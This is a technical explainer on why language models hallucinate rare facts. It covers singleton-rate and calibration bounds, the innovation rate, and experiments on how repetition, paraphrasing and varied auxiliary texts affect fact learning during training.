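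The last step is to show that the model marks many items incorrectly. The training data contains no information about the birthdays it leaves out, so we can treat them as if they were drawn after training. The model's marks for those people are then right only half the time on average, so the share of incorrect marks is at least about half the missing mass. Twice that share is therefore at least about the missing mass, which is close to the singleton rate.

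### What δ measures, and why training keeps it small

Let A be the set of all question-and-response pairs for which the model gives the response a probability above 1/min|E_c|, which is 1/364 for birthdays. Then:

δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|

Here p̂(A) is how often the model produces responses in A, and p(A) is how often the source produces them. If the model produces them 70% of the time and the source 80% of the time, δ is 0.10. Someone with access to the training text can estimate δ by sampling from the text and from the model, then comparing the two shares. (Kalai and Vempala use δ for something else: the probability that their bound fails.)

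A small δ is a weak requirement, because even a model that has learned nothing and gives every possible response the same probability has a δ of zero. Also, δ measures calibration at only one threshold, whereas standard measures combine many.

Pretraining tends to make δ small because of the quantity it minimizes. This quantity, called cross-entropy, is the average of −ln p̂(x) over training examples x, so it is low when the model gives high probabilities to the actual text. Suppose someone multiplies the probability of every response in A by a factor s, then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The cross-entropy becomes:

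L(s) = L(1) − p(A) ln s + ln(1 + (s − 1) p̂(A))

At s = 1, the slope of this curve is p̂(A) − p(A), and its absolute value is δ. With 70% and 80%, the slope is −0.10, so slightly raising the probabilities in A would reduce the cross-entropy. Training makes adjustments that reduce the cross-entropy. If no small adjustment would reduce it further, and the model is flexible enough to make this particular one, then δ must be close to zero.

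This argument assumes that training has already made the easy improvements to the model, which is a stronger condition than low cross-entropy. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a model that outputs the word "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise behaves like an ordinary language model. It hallucinates less than 1% of the time, yet its cross-entropy is at most about 6.6 bits per document worse, a small amount for a long document. Ordinary training would quickly remove this behavior.

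Measurements support the idea that base models are well calibrated, although none measures δ itself. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) finds on four datasets that base models are also calibrated on the meaning of their open-ended answers, and derives this from how training minimizes loss. Both the plots and the paper compare a model's confidence with how often its answers are correct, which is the other sense of calibration.

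### How a model can escape the bound

The theorem holds for any model, but it guarantees hallucination only when δ is small. The argument that δ is small depends on the cross-entropy objective, so it applies to base models. Later training often uses other objectives, such as rewards for good answers, and can increase δ.

The table compares four models that have memorized every birthday in the training text, for a missing mass of 20% and a source that never responds with "I don't know".

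| What the model does | δ | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random among all dates for people it hasn't seen | 0 | About 20% |
| Says "I don't know" about people it hasn't seen | 0.20 | 0% |
| Says "I don't know" to every question | 1 | 0% |
| Picks one date with full confidence for each person it hasn't seen | About 0.20 | About 20% |

A model that outputs "I don't know" about unseen people can avoid hallucinating because it abstains far more often than the source does. Its δ is 0.20, which makes the bound of 0.18 − δ negative. Kalai and colleagues make the same point with a database of questions and answers that returns "I don't know" for anything else. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, and that training a model to abstain is one way to avoid it. Poor calibration alone doesn't prevent hallucination, since the confident guesser has almost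 the same δ as the abstaining model but is wrong as often as the random guesser.

If the training text contains many "I don't know" responses to birthday questions, fewer examples contain an answer, the singleton rate is lower, and a calibrated model abstains more. Web text rarely contains such responses, because people seldom publish a page to say they don't know someone's birthday.

### Statements outside the training text

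Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. They kept most of Kalai and Vempala's setting but replaced calibration with a simpler property, the innovation rate, which is the total probability a model gives to statements that don't appear in its training text.

In one direction the link with hallucination is obvious. All the training statements are true, so a false statement must be new, and the hallucination rate can't exceed the innovation rate. The other direction needs two assumptions: true statements are rare, and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Let K be the largest number of facts the world could contain, and |U| the number of unseen statements. Then with a probability of at least 1 − η:

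hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(η|U|))

If at most one unseen statement in a million is true and η is 1%, at least 99.99% of the model's new statements are false. This bound holds whether or not the model is calibrated, and more training text doesn't weaken it.

Das and Srivastava also prove a result that holds with a higher probability, 1 − K/|U|, but promises less:

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate ÷ (K + 1)

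Almost all statements that a model has not seen in training are false. If the model spreads probability over many of them, most of that probability therefore goes to false statements. If it concentrates the probability on a few, those are probably false too, because the model has no basis for choosing true ones.

So a badly calibrated model avoids hallucinating only if it stops producing new statements. This explains the last table quite well, since the confident guesser still makes new statements about unseen people, while the abstaining model makes none.

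The innovation rate is also practical to measure, because a developer can generate text and check whether it appears in the training data. However, its link to singletons is much weaker. Das and Srivastava prove that the innovation rate is at least the missing mass divided by K + 1, minus the miscalibration. In a world with a million facts and a missing mass of 20%, this guarantees an innovation rate of only 0.00002%. Kalai and Vempala's bound is far stronger, but it also assumes that all unseen statements have the same expected frequency in the source.

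In the small experiments in *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava trained simple n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it, on 2,350 short customer reviews. They asked a person and four language models whether each generated text could be a review. The share of texts judged not to be reviews closely followed the innovation rate. This is weak evidence about hallucinated facts because the judges assessed whether the text made sense, not whether it was true. Miao and Kearns (2025) ran larger tests in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, where they varied the singleton rate directly.

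### Are unseen facts equally likely to be true?

All of these results assume that a model can't distinguish unseen truths from unseen falsehoods. This is almost true for birthdays but less accurate for birthplaces, since a model trained on many Scandinavian surnames could predict Edda Thorvik's country of birth much better than chance. Kalai and Vempala allow for some of this predictability by letting an unseen statement be up to r times as likely to be true as the average one. The error term for false alternatives then becomes r times larger, which barely weakens the bound when r is small but makes it useless when r is large.

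*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption for scientific facts, since it makes almost everything new that a model produces false and discovery practically impossible. In the paper's version, some unseen statements are plausible candidates, each with a probability between α and β of being true. Among the candidates a model produces, the expected ratio of discoveries to hallucinations lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If every candidate has an even chance of being true, the model is expected to make one discovery per hallucination.

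They tested this by training two open models to propose a material's chemical formula from its properties and the elements it contains. They varied the share of training examples that were singletons, meaning here that no other example contained the same set of elements. They counted a proposal as a discovery if it exactly matched a material that first appeared in a database after the training data was collected. More singletons led to more discoveries in both models, and the same was true in a second task on editing DNA sequences. When they tested one of the models on held-out materials from the same database snapshot as its training data, both discoveries and hallucinations rose with the singleton rate.

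They also repeated part of the training three or five times on the same examples. Calibration error then grew with the singleton rate, and the number of discoveries stopped rising. This fits the theory, in which miscalibration weakens the relationship between singletons and new statements. Because they further trained existing models on narrow tasks, the experiments don't show how large these effects are in pretraining. They do suggest that the singleton rate is best understood as a measure of how many new statements a model will make. The share of those statements that are false depends on how predictable the facts are.

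### Errors in the training text, and different wordings

The theorems assume that every training statement is true. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucination when some statements are false, because models can learn and repeat errors such as the misprinted obituary. The singleton rate doesn't measure these repeated errors, which add to the hallucinations caused by missing facts.

Kalai and colleagues also assume that users ask about facts in the same proportions as those facts appear in the training examples. They expect higher error rates when this is false, but the rates could also be lower. The missing mass for users' questions is smaller than the singleton rate implies if they mostly ask about Einstein, and larger if they mostly ask about their neighbours.

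Finally, Theorem 2 assumes that each fact can be written in only one way. This is reasonable when the question specifies a format, such as day and month in digits. In ordinary text, however, a program that compares exact wording would count three differently worded statements of Thorvik's birthday as three singletons instead of one fact stated three times. This makes the measured singleton rate too high, along with the floor calculated from it.

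Kalai and Vempala avoid this in theory by counting facts instead of sentences, but they acknowledge that calibration on facts can be impossible to compute in practice. Das and Srivastava tried a workaround that counts a generated sentence as new only if its similarity score with every training sentence is below 0.95. That may suit customer reviews, but it would probably fail for birthdays. The false sentence "Edda Thorvik was born on 15 March 1931" is almost identical to the true one, so the program could easily treat it as a repeat.

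## Does the singleton bound still hold when rare facts are rephrased many times?

The bound still holds if the singleton rate is calculated from source documents rather than training texts. For example, if a developer adds ten rewordings of every document, no birthday appears only once in the training texts, so their singleton rate is zero. But rewording doesn't add the birthdays that were missing from the documents, so a base model still has to guess them.

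### Why counting the reworded text fails

The earlier birthday example had 100 million statements, a singleton rate of 0.20 and a floor of 0.18 − δ on the rate of wrong answers. Suppose all ten rewordings of each statement keep the birthday, although real ones sometimes drop facts. The training text then contains 1.1 billion statements, and each birthday appears at least 11 times, so the singleton rate is zero. The bound is then negative, and the floor seems to disappear.

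The sample of ten statements shows what goes wrong:

| | Original statements | With ten rewordings of each |
|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | 5 | 55 |
| Marie Curie | 3 | 33 |
| Edda Thorvik | 1 | 11 |
| The local baker | 1 | 11 |
| Total | 10 | 110 |
| Singletons | 2 | 0 |
| Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass | 20% | 0% |

Rewording doesn't change what people write next, so there is still about a 20% chance that the next statement from the source concerns someone new.

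The Good-Turing estimate assumes that each statement is a random draw from the source. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version of Kalai and colleagues' work published in *Nature*, gives the guarantee for independent samples. Rewordings aren't independent, because once Thorvik's obituary is in the sample, ten more statements of the same birthday follow automatically. Removing one of the 11 leaves ten, so the birthday looks like common knowledge. A fair test removes an original statement together with its ten rewordings. In two cases out of ten, the remaining text doesn't mention the person at all, so the estimate is 20% again.

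Removing duplicates isn't a safe fix. If the developer keeps only one statement of each birthday, the sample shrinks to four statements, all singletons, and the estimate rises to 100%. The correct count merges Thorvik's 11 statements into one but keeps Einstein's five independent sources separate. Counting this way requires a record of which document each training text came from.

Ordinary web text has a milder form of the same problem, because websites copy one another. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that real training data contains duplicates and isn't made up of independent draws. Rephrasing makes the problem much larger and more systematic.

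### What the theorem covers

Theorem 2 of Kalai and colleagues applies to "any algorithm which takes N training samples" and outputs a model. It sets no conditions on what the algorithm does with the samples. It could read them once, read them fifty times, or have another model reword them and then train on the result. So "reword, then train" is one of the algorithms that the theorem covers. Kalai and colleagues don't discuss rewording, so this is a deduction from the wording of the theorem and not a result they state. The bound becomes:

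err ≥ sr(source) − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ(source)

Here N is the number of original examples, sr(source) is the singleton rate among them, and δ(source) compares the model's responses with those of the original source rather than the reworded text. Rewording doesn't change the first three terms, so the lower bound in the birthday example is 0.18 − δ(source).

Using the number of reworded texts for N would be a mistake, especially for small collections. With 10,000 source documents, the sample-size term is 0.90, which makes the bound useless. Rewording each document a hundred times would produce a million texts but leave the term at 0.90, whereas a million independent documents would reduce it to 0.118.

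The proof supports this reading because it relies on the algorithm's output being independent of birthdays missing from the sample. A rewriter that works only from the sample preserves this independence, even if it chooses its words at random, because those random choices contain no information about the missing birthdays.

Theorem 2 assumes that each fact can be written in only one way. This assumption applies to the original examples and the model's final answers, so the text in between can still be reworded. Kalai and Vempala's older bound, which counts facts instead of sentences, doesn't need the assumption. It also covers any algorithm and measures miscalibration against the original source.

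### Does training still keep δ small?

It is less certain that δ stays small when the text is reworded. Pretraining tends to make δ small because it trains a model to match its training text. But reworded text is no longer a random sample of the source, so a model can match it well and still match the source badly.

Rewording every document equally often doesn't change any fact's share of the text. Einstein accounts for half of the statements in both columns of the table. But it lowers the share of statements that introduce a new person, from four of the ten original statements to four of the 110 in the larger set. Training on the larger set therefore rewards a model less for assigning probability to people who haven't appeared in the text, so δ(source) could grow.

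Training on the same examples several times disturbed calibration (here the match between confidence and accuracy) in an experiment by Uzunoglu and colleagues. Extra passes led to more correct discoveries when singletons were rare, but a single pass worked best when they were common. The experiment used exact repetition and mainly measured discoveries, so it doesn't show how rewording affects hallucination.

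A larger δ weakens the guarantee without necessarily reducing hallucination, as with the model that confidently picks a date for every unseen person.

Developers who want to measure δ should therefore compare the model's output with the original documents. The same applies to a version of the bound that Miao and Kearns derived for cases where the source distribution is unknown:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − √(D/2) − sampling terms

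To calculate D, a developer sorts statements into bands by the probability the model assigns them. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the share of training statements in each band and the total probability the model assigns to that band, so it measures how different the two distributions are. If the training statements are rewordings, both the singleton rate and D will be misleading.

### Facts seen once and facts never seen

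Rewording can still prevent many wrong answers. The floor comes from facts that are absent from the sample, but a real base model also gets many singleton facts wrong, because the effect of a single exposure fades. More exposures can help with those. The error rates and the split between the first two rows in this example are invented:

| What the question is about | Share of questions | Wrong answers before rewording | Wrong answers after rewording |
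|---|---|---|---|
| A fact with several sources | 65% | 2% | 2% |
| A singleton fact | 15% | 80% | 20% |
| A fact absent from the sample | 20% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| All questions | 100% | 33% | 24% |

Rewording probably lets a model recall Thorvik's birthday when it would otherwise have forgotten it, but doesn't help with the neighbour's birthday, which no document mentions. Even if the model learned every fact in the sample perfectly, it would still be wrong on about 20% of questions unless it abstained.

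The measured error rate therefore depends heavily on the choice of test questions. If a developer writes all the questions from the source documents, the test covers only the first two rows, and the overall error rate falls from about 17% to 5%. This test would miss hallucinations about people absent from the documents, so the developer could wrongly conclude that rewording had nearly eliminated hallucination.

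### How hallucination could fall below the floor

The rewriter may add facts it learned during its own training. For example, it might include the neighbour's birthday in a reworded obituary. The model's output then depends on a birthday that isn't in the original sample, so the proof no longer works for that sample alone. If the rewriter's training text is an independent sample from the same source, the theorem should still apply to the two samples combined, with the singleton rate calculated across both.

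A rewriter's own knowledge probably helps little with obscure birthdays. Rewriters can be small, like the one behind FinePhrase, and small models mostly recall well-known facts, which the original documents probably already contain. A rewriter may also guess, which would put false birthdays into the training text.

A model can also produce fewer new statements. Suppose a developer adds ten rewordings of each of the five statements about Einstein and rewords nothing else. The sample now has 60 statements, of which 55 are about Einstein and 2, or about 3%, are singletons. A model that matches this text will write about new people roughly 3% of the time instead of 20%, so it will invent fewer birthdays when it writes freely. This is because it will write about Einstein nearly all the time, which also makes it badly calibrated to the source.

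New statements are much harder to avoid when a user asks a direct question. If the user asks when Thorvik's neighbour was born, every date the model could give is an unseen statement, and the model can't answer by repeating a fact it has seen, such as Einstein's birthday. It has to abstain or guess. Abstaining would avoid the hallucination, but rewording alone gives the model no examples of abstaining, because a faithful rewording of an obituary still contains a date.

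### Repeating everything and repeating a little

Miao and Kearns (2026) tested how the singleton rate and repetition affect hallucination. Their experiments used exact copies instead of rewordings, but they show why it matters whether a developer repeats every document or only some.

The first experiments used bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Each training fact was an entry from the film database IMDb that listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. A bigram model can easily join the first half of one entry to the second half of another, for example by giving *Dune: Part Two* the wrong director.

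To control the singleton rate, they copied each fact a random number of times and drew the training sample from the enlarged collection. The number of copies followed a Pareto distribution, in which most values are small and a few are very large:

f(x) = γ / x^(γ+1), for x ≥ 1

A low γ gives many facts a large number of copies, so few appear only once in the sample, while a high γ makes nearly every fact a singleton. Gaussian and Poisson distributions were also tried, but they didn't produce a wide enough range of singleton rates.

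As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. This is consistent with the bound, because miscalibration also rose and the bound subtracts it. Das and Srivastava repeated the experiment and found that the hallucination rate exactly matched the share of generated statements that were new.

Miao and Kearns then kept the singleton rate of the original sample fixed and repeated some of the examples. Repeating the entire sample had no effect, because multiplying every count by the same number leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. For example, if one director follows a film title in three entries out of four, the model gives that director a probability of 3/4, and doubling every count gives 6/8, which is the same.

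Repeating 312 of the 5,000 examples (about 6%) once more cut hallucination by half in some cases, mostly when the singleton rate was high, while miscalibration increased. The drop is surprisingly large, since the repetition only raises those examples from about 6% of the total to about 12%.

Uniform repetition doesn't change a bigram model, because the model depends only on ratios of counts. This finding can't be assumed to hold for large language models, because every additional training step changes a neural network, and extra exposures can strengthen weak memories and disturb calibration.

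### The same test in neural networks

In their second set of experiments, Miao and Kearns generated 10,000 biographies. Each gave a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer, in one of four templates. They again used Pareto sampling, with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. They then further trained two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2, two older families of pretrained models. Lower singleton rates led to faster learning, fewer hallucinations and better accuracy.

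In their main test, on T5-Small, the singleton rate was 27.65%. Two-thirds of the way through training, they began repeating a randomly chosen 5% of the examples ten times. Hallucination fell by about 40%, while miscalibration rose and stayed high.

The 40% refers to biographies the model wrote freely. Miao and Kearns separately measured how often the model was wrong when completing a prompt such as a person's name followed by "'s birthday is". After the repetition began, this error rate dipped slightly and then settled at about its earlier level, while it kept falling in the model trained without repetition. So the repetition reduced invented facts in free writing, but the model missed some of the accuracy it would have gained from ordinary training. This fits the Einstein example, in which a model hallucinates less by writing about what it knows best but gets no better at answering questions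 about anyone else.

The best time to repeat examples depended on the type of model:

| Models | Repetition early in training | Repetition late in training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small and T5-Large | Little or no change in hallucination | Less hallucination | Little or no change |
| GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large | Less hallucination, by 8–10% | More hallucination | Little or no change |

T5 reads an input with one part and writes the output with another, while GPT-2 continues a text from left to right. Most current language models work like GPT-2, so the 8–10% reduction is probably a better guide to them than the 40%. Miao and Kearns suggest that the different attention mechanisms explain the reversal, but they didn't test this. They report significant reductions in hallucination in six of eight configurations, but the tests they describe compare miscalibration before and after the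 repetition, not hallucination.

They think the reduction occurs because repetition makes the model overconfident about some facts, so it draws less often from the large pool of uncertain statements, where true and false ones look alike. They warn that the model could bring up the repeated facts too often. They compare this to Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's model that constantly mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers amplified one internal feature.

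These experiments only partly match pretraining on rephrased text. They repeated exact copies, whereas rephrasing varies the wording, which may change how well a model learns the fact. The biographies followed templates, and the models had already been pretrained on ordinary text. Real pipelines resemble the selective version more than the uniform one, since NVIDIA reworded some tiers of web pages in Nemotron-CC far more than others. But NVIDIA selected pages by quality, while Miao and Kearns selected examples at random.

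Miao and Kearns expect that repeating singletons specifically would reduce hallucination more than repeating random examples, because random selection also repeats facts the model has already learned. They left this for future work. If they are right, a pipeline would do best to reword documents like Thorvik's obituary most often. That could help the model answer questions about Thorvik, but the model would still have to guess or abstain when asked about the neighbour.

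## Does rewording a fact teach it better than repeating it?

Rewording a fact usually teaches it better than repeating it, but how much better depends on how the model must use the fact and how much other text it is trained on in the meantime. A model trained on one biography hundreds of times may reproduce it perfectly and still fail to answer a simple question about the person. If the wording and order vary across the same number of exposures, the model can answer such questions almost perfectly.

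### Reciting a biography and answering questions about it

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work. A program wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, with one fact per sentence, using one of about 50 templates for each sentence. They trained small models only on these biographies, then on questions and answers about half of the people to teach the models the question format. They tested the models on questions about the other half, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched exactly.

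After 540 passes over one biography per person, a 124-million-parameter model could continue the biographies almost perfectly, but it correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the held-out half of the people. More than half of that score came from questions about birth dates, which directly followed the name in every biography. A 682-million-parameter model also failed after 1,350 passes.

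So a model can memorize a sentence without being able to use the fact in it. It could complete "Edda Thorvik was born on" if the obituary contained those words, but might be unable to answer "When is Edda Thorvik's birthday?" Further training on questions didn't fix this, no matter how the researchers adjusted that training.

What did fix it was varying the biographies:

| Biographies of each person in the training text | Correct answers about held-out people |
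|---|---|
| One wording, one fixed order | 9.7% |
| One wording, one random order | 4.4% |
| One wording, five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, one fixed order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

Training length stayed the same, so each person's facts should have had an exposure count of about 540 in every row. The source count was always one. Rewording alone raised accuracy to 41%, while rewording and shuffling sentences together raised it to 96.6%. Shuffling alone helped more than rewording alone, so a pipeline that replaces words but keeps the original sentence order may miss much of the benefit.

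### Where the model attaches the fact

To find out why order matters, Allen-Zhu and Li froze each trained model and fitted a simple classifier to predict later facts in a biography from the model's internal state at chosen earlier points. If the classifier can predict the employer before any other fact has appeared, the model has linked the employer to the person's name.

When each person had one fixed biography, the classifier named the right employer about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently learned something like "the person who was born on 2 October 1996 and studied communications at MIT works at Meta". A question gives only the name, so the model lacks the other facts it needs to answer. When each person had five shuffled wordings, the classifier predicted all six facts almost perfectly before the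 first one appeared.

They also gave the models a name with no other text. The accuracy of a classifier on this input closely followed the accuracy of the answers to questions. This fits the results for shuffling: if the order varies, the name is the only reliable clue to each fact, and so the model has to use it. (Mixing questions about some of the people into pretraining also taught the models to answer questions about the others.)

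The failure may be less severe for a real piano tuner than the 9.7% suggests. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five shuffled biographies each. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Web text contains many people described in different ways by different writers, so a model may learn from them to attach facts to names, and then do the same for Edda Thorvik. But the extra text had to resemble the biographies. General text from Wikipedia and books improved the model's English but did not have this effect.

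### Paraphrases against explanations in other genres

Biographies written from templates are a poor guide to documents whose facts depend on one another. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 36 real documents: 12 computer science papers, 12 opinions from US appeals courts and 12 medical case reports. All appeared after the cutoff date of OLMo-2's training text, and a search of that text found no matches.

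They continued the pretraining of OLMo-2 base models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters for 100 steps. Every step included text about the documents, and ordinary web text filled the rest of the batch. There were four conditions:

- **Source:** the original documents, repeated.
- **Paraphrases:** the originals and nine paraphrases of each, in rotation.
- **Paraphrases plus auxiliary views:** the same texts, alongside textbook chapters, blog posts and forum-style questions and answers about the same content.
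- **Auxiliary views only:** the textbook chapters, blog posts and forum texts without the originals or paraphrases.

Each condition had the same number of tokens about the documents, 41 million in the main runs. The originals total about 211,000 tokens, so the source condition contained each document roughly 195 times.

The tests came in two kinds. Factual items asked for something that a single sentence of the original states. Inference items required the model to combine statements or draw a conclusion. Both kinds came as sentences to complete and as multiple-choice questions. These are the multiple-choice results for the 7-billion-parameter model in the setting closest to real pretraining, where Lee and colleagues resumed an earlier snapshot with its original data and settings and a batch of 1,024 sequences:

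| Training text | Factual questions | Inference questions |
|---|---|---|
| None of the documents | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Source | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Paraphrases plus auxiliary views | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Auxiliary views only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Paraphrases did no better than repetition here, with a difference of about one question on the 322 inference questions. Auxiliary views alone beat repetition by 5.1 points on factual questions and by 8.8 points (about 28 questions) on inference questions. The gains are still modest in absolute terms, since the model got more than half of the factual questions wrong even in the best condition.

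The ranking was different on the completion tests. The model trained on a mixture of paraphrases and auxiliary views gave the correct endings of factual sentences the highest probability. The model trained only on auxiliary views gave them a lower probability than the model trained on the originals, probably because the auxiliary views often leave out the original words. The exact answer phrase appeared in the originals for 70% of the factual items and in the auxiliary views for 33%.

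An explanation of why a term cancels in an equation can help a model recognize the answer even if the explanation uses other words, but an explanation that leaves out the date of Thorvik's birthday can't help a model learn it. The advantage of auxiliary views is well supported for connected knowledge but largely untested for isolated facts such as birthdays.

Auxiliary views hardly helped the 1-billion-parameter model, but an advantage appeared at 7 billion parameters and grew with model size up to 32 billion. At 32 billion, training on auxiliary views alone gave the best multiple-choice scores on both factual and inference questions. Adding auxiliary views to paraphrases also improved the multiple-choice scores of five models from other series, by 1.2 to 3.3 points on factual questions and 0.3 to 5.9 points on inference questions.

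To check whether the rewriting model, GPT-5-mini, was just passing on its own knowledge, Lee and colleagues produced the auxiliary views with 11 configurations of different models. The trained model's factual accuracy was between 38.5% and 40.5% in every case, compared with 37.7% for paraphrases. The most effective text came from gpt-oss-20B, the rewriter that had the least knowledge of the subjects. Rewriters that produced more text gave better results, which suggests that variety matters more than the rewriter's expertise.

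Text that doesn't state the facts can help too. In one comparison on the papers and court opinions, part of the token budget went to textbook chapters on background knowledge, written to exclude the documents' own ideas. This gave slightly smaller gains on factual completions than using the whole budget for paraphrases, and almost identical gains on inference completions, a result that exposure count alone can't explain.

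### Why the earlier reports disagreed

Before this study, the evidence on paraphrasing seemed contradictory. Allen-Zhu and Li found a very large benefit, while Chang and colleagues found that exact copies and paraphrases taught facts about equally well in the end.

Lee and colleagues propose that the size of the training batch explains the difference. In a separate experiment with six of their documents, they varied the batch size. With batches of 64 sequences, repeating the originals improved the 7-billion-parameter model's inference completions for about 20 exposures. The scores then levelled off and fell sharply because the model was overfitting, meaning it fitted the exact text so closely that it became worse at anything else. Paraphrases prevented this collapse, and the model kept improving for about 40 exposures.

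Larger batches also prevented it, probably because they contain more ordinary web text per step. With batches of 256 sequences, repetition was nearly as good as paraphrasing on inference items. On factual items, paraphrasing helped models of 7 billion parameters and above when batches were small, but repetition was better for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models at a batch size of 256. At 1,024, neither had a consistent advantage, as the table above shows.

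The two earlier studies were far apart on this scale:

| | Allen-Zhu and Li | Chang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per batch | About 49,000 | About 4.2 million |
| Other text in the batch | None | Almost all of it |
| Exposures per fact | About 540 | 10 |
| Test | Answering a question about the fact | Probability of the right ending to a sentence |

Batch size is probably part of the explanation, but the other rows could matter just as much. Ten exposures are too few to reach the collapse, which began after about 20, and Allen-Zhu and Li's models had no other text to protect them from overfitting at any batch size. The tests also differ. Allen-Zhu and Li's models could continue the training sentences even when trained without rewording, so a test like the one Chang and colleagues used might have shown a much smaller benefit from rewording.

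Lee and colleagues found that paraphrasing slightly hurt a 1-billion-parameter model, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li found that it greatly helped a model about eight times smaller. Model size can't explain the disagreement, which more likely arose because the smaller model was trained only on biographies. If so, paraphrasing is most valuable when a developer trains a model intensively on a small collection, and least valuable when the facts are scattered across trillions of tokens.

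### Ten rewordings or ten passes

*Kimi K2* reports an experiment with a much larger model. Training once on each of ten different rewordings of wiki text gave a SimpleQA score 5.18 points higher than training ten times on the original text. Training ten times on one rewording gave a score in between.

Ten passes over a single rewording are as repetitive as ten passes over the original, yet they account for 3.63 points of the total 5.18-point gain. Variety among rewordings accounts for the other 1.55. About 70% of the gain therefore came from the reworded text itself, which may state facts more clearly than the wiki text or resemble the test questions more closely. The rewriter may also have added facts, although the team compared the meaning of each rewording with its source.

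The prompts also called for different styles and perspectives, not just different words, so these rewordings probably fall somewhere between paraphrases and auxiliary views. The pipeline reworded long documents segment by segment, with the earlier context included, to avoid losing information.

Near-copies on the web are a weaker form of variation. In an early comparison, *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) trained 7-billion-parameter models either on up to four near-copies of each document or on one copy read four times. Training on near-copies gave a score of 37.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, compared with 32.4% for exact copies. A second pair of runs gave 25.1% and 25.3%, respectively, but these scores provide little evidence either way because both are close to the 25% expected from guessing. The paper calls for more work on the question.

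For remembering the text itself, small changes hardly matter. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, inserted 100-token sequences into books, ten times each, and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them. They then measured how well the model's predictions separated sequences it had read from new ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Version of the sequence in training | Score |
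|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| The original and nine versions with 4 tokens changed | 0.87 |
| The original and nine versions with 32 tokens changed | 0.68 |
| One copy | 0.59 |

A version with a few words changed therefore helps the model memorize the original wording almost as much as another copy would. The more the wording changes, the less each version helps. This is a drawback if the aim is to reproduce the passage, but not necessarily if the aim is to answer questions about it.

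### Learning facts one after another

Repetition does especially badly when a model learns facts in sequence with no other text in between. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained Qwen3-4B on twenty invented facts, one at a time. One fact was that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. In one condition, the model repeatedly saw the same statement in two formats. In the other, it saw 24 varied examples: rewordings, questions with answers, consequences in a described situation, and contrasts with common beliefs.

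Strict grading required the right answer to the question. Lenient grading also accepted a reply that stated the fact but didn't apply it. For example, when asked whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen, a model might reply that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C without saying that the vessel would melt. After training on one fact by repetition, the model could often state the fact but not apply it, and lenient scores exceeded strict scores by 26–28 points. With varied examples, the gap was only 3–4 points.

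Increasing repetition from 24 training steps to 192 didn't consistently improve performance on questions that required the model to apply the fact or combine it with other knowledge. By contrast, training on 24 examples that only asked for or restated the fact, without working through its consequences, reduced the gap from 27.4 to 5.4 points. But paraphrases may not help with every kind of request. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), training with paraphrased statements left accuracy on list-style requests at 0.3%.

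After all twenty facts, the model trained by repetition answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen correctly, compared with 46% for varied examples. A second set of invented facts gave 2.9% and 36.8%. The surprising part is which training caused the difference. O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact by either method, then ten more facts by either method, and tested the first:

| How the model learned the first fact | Later facts repeated | Later facts varied |
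|---|---|---|
| By repetition | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| From varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Varied examples of the later facts protected the first fact, but how the model had learned the first fact made no clear difference. The model partly retained facts it could no longer use. When the repetition-trained model failed every question about a fact, the fact's statement still kept a median of 69% of its log-probability gain from the original training. About 69% of the wrong answers in these cases contained material from a later fact.

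Part of the effect may come from how much training changes the model. O'Neill and colleagues note that repeating one sentence changes the model's parameters more than the same number of varied steps does, and larger changes cause more forgetting. Even with varied training, the average score on a small set of general tests fell from 81.0% to 62.3% after twenty facts. The model trained on one example at a time with no web text mixed in, and repetition should do worst under those conditions. The 1% and 46% figures are good evidence about updating a finished model with a few facts, but weak evidence about pretraining.

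### Does exposure in another language count?

Rewording a fact by translating it helps very little in pretraining when the two languages use different scripts, even though translation changes every word and keeps the fact.

*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* measures this with 2,048 invented facts. The researchers trained models on two languages in equal amounts and inserted each fact 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, in all 16 combinations. They then fitted this formula to the accuracy on questions in language A:

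accuracy = α + β_A × (exposures in A) + β_B × (exposures in B)

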